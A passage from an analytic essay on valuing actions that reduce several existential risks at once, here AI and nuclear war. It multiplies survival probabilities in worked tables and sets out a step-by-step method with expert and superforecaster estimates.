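Another commenter pointed out that the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than its result. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is at least 0.001% must put the risk at 0.0001% or more on average, even if they think it is otherwise negligible. Even if that 0.0001% covered the whole period to 2100, it would be over two thousand times Grilo's estimate of 1 in 2.3 billion. These objections are good reasons to reject that estimate, but they don't show that the risk of extinction is anywhere near 1%.

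The commenter who thinks most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect agrees with Grilo about direct extinction and considers Ord's estimate too high. The commenter also fears that an all-out war could release a secret arsenal of biological weapons. Grilo asked for evidence for this claim.

Nuclear war's indirect effects could reduce the chance of survival as much as the nuclear risk in the running example. A 10% chance of a war that lowered the chance of surviving AI from 75% to 67.5% would reduce the overall chance of survival by 0.75 percentage points, the same as an independent nuclear risk of 1%. Grilo's calculation therefore isn't enough to determine how much nuclear work is worth, even if it is right about extinction.

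### An action that reduces both risks

Suppose rival governments agree to set up a secure crisis line and to warn each other of serious AI accidents. In the running example, this lowers the AI risk from 25% to 24% and the nuclear risk from 1% to 0.8%. The agreement raises the survival probability by 1.142 percentage points, from 0.75 × 0.99 = 74.25% to 0.76 × 0.992 = 75.392%.

The table divides this gain into its parts, and repeats the calculation for an AI risk that falls from 90% to 89%.

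| | AI risk starts at 25% | AI risk starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without the agreement | 74.25% | 9.9% |
| Survival with the agreement | 75.392% | 10.912% |
| Gain from the AI cut alone | 0.99 points | 0.99 points |
| Gain from the nuclear cut alone | 0.15 points | 0.02 points |
| Interaction term | 0.002 points | 0.002 points |
| **Total gain in survival** | **1.142 points** | **1.012 points** |
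| Sum of the two cuts in risk | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

Adding the two cuts gives 1.2 percentage points in both cases. This overstates the gain in survival probability by about 5% when the AI risk starts at 25% and by 19% when it starts at 90%. In the second case, the nuclear cut raises survival probability by only a tenth of its size. The total gain shrinks much less because most of it comes from the AI cut, whose effect the nuclear risk reduces by only 1%.

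### When is simple addition accurate enough?

The next table varies both risks and shows the gain in survival probability in percentage points. In every case, the agreement lowers the AI risk by one percentage point and the nuclear risk by a fifth.

| Nuclear risk | AI risk 5% | AI risk 10% | AI risk 25% | AI risk 50% | AI risk 90% | Sum of the two cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.018 | 1.017 | 1.014 | 1.009 | 1.001 | 1.02 |
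| 1% | 1.182 | 1.172 | 1.142 | 1.092 | 1.012 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1.91 | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.82 | 2.72 | 2.42 | 1.92 | 1.12 | 3.0 |

Addition works well in the top two rows unless the AI risk is very high. If both risks are 10%, addition overstates the gain by about a tenth. If the nuclear risk is 10% and the AI risk is 90%, it gives nearly three times the true gain. A nuclear risk of 10% is well above the published estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe, but some people expect a very high risk from AI. Answers to the February 2026 survey ranged up to 95%, though they covered the risk from all causes together.

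The error is larger for an action that reduces only the nuclear risk, since no reduction in AI risk dilutes it. Adding the risks then overstates the gain by a third if the AI risk is 25%, and by a factor of ten if it is 90%.

These effects are small for someone who thinks all the risks are low. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and its experts put it at 6%. Other dangers would therefore reduce the value of any single programme by at most 1% on the superforecasters' estimate, or 6% on the experts'.

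### Valuing an action without double counting

The same calculation works for any action that affects several independent risks:

1. Choose one period and one definition of catastrophe, and use them for every danger.
2. Estimate each risk as it would be if no other danger struck first.
3. Estimate the risks again with the action in place, including any that it would increase.
4. Multiply the chances of surviving each danger, once without the action and once with it, and subtract the first result from the second.
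5. If the action might fail, repeat step 4 for success and for failure, and weight each result by its probability.
6. Repeat the whole calculation with the highest and lowest estimates that seem credible.

Forecasters could easily count a nuclear war started by AI twice, once under each risk. In the 2026 survey, some participants thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve it. An analyst should assign a war started by AI to only one of the two risks. If a war would change the risk from AI, the analyst also needs separate probabilities of surviving AI with and without the war.

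Cuts in the same risk don't simply add up either. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected a 25% cut in the risk of nuclear catastrophe from a network that lets governments talk during a crisis. They expected a 20% cut from failsafe reviews, in which each nuclear power looks for ways its weapons could go off or be launched by mistake. If each policy removes its share of whatever risk the other leaves, the two together remove 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 40%, not 45%. The experts expected all six policies in the survey together to halve the risk.

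The fifth step can change the result more than the product rule does. Experts gave failsafe reviews a 15% chance of adoption, or 30% if someone spent $500 million promoting them, and expected the reviews to cut the risk by 20%. The spending would therefore cut the risk by 3% on average (0.15 × 20%). If the same proportion applies to the 1% existential risk in the running example, the spending raises survival by 0.03 × 0.75, or 0.0225 percentage points. Superforecasters expected the spending to raise the chance of adoption only from 7% to 10%, and the reviews to cut the risk by only 10%. Their figures give a gain of 0.00225 percentage points, a tenth as much.

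To compare such a gain with other uses of the money, an analyst still has to multiply it by the value of surviving, which depends on the dangers that remain in later centuries.

### Why a ratio of risks is not a ratio of priorities

Whether a dollar does more good spent on AI or on nuclear war depends on how much it would reduce each risk. An AI risk of 25% and a nuclear risk of 1% don't by themselves make a dollar spent on AI 25 times as useful. On the nuclear experts' figures, spending $500 million to promote failsafe reviews raises the chance of survival by 0.0225 points. The same money spent on AI safety would do more good only if it lowered the AI risk by more than about 0.023 points.

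The ratio of the risks also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. By Ord's estimates, AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The tournament's superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but about half as likely to kill more than a tenth of humanity.

Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 900. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether even that range is wide enough. It also notes that the estimates describe the size of each risk, not how easy it is to reduce or how much others are already doing about it.

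The superforecasters' spending choices illustrate the difference. When they divided an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave the largest share to AI, although they considered nuclear war the more likely catastrophe. At the end of the tournament, they also divided $50 billion for a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the risks, and they gave the most to nuclear war. They may have thought that AI risk was underfunded compared with nuclear risk.

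Grilo tried to allow for existing spending by dividing each risk by the money already going towards reducing it. By this measure, AI carries about 60 million times as much extinction risk per dollar as nuclear war. But Grilo expects the best AI grants to be far less than 60 million times as cost-effective as the best nuclear grants, partly because nuclear work has indirect benefits. A commenter added that charities may still have plenty to do where government budgets are large, since they can challenge and advise governments in ways that governments won't fund.

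The timing of AI could change the comparison again. If AI arrives in seven years and ends the nuclear danger, failsafe reviews have only a tenth as much risk to reduce, and the gain from promoting them falls from 0.0225 points to about 0.002. Spending the $500 million on AI safety would then be better than promoting the reviews if it cut the AI risk by even a ten-thousandth of its size.
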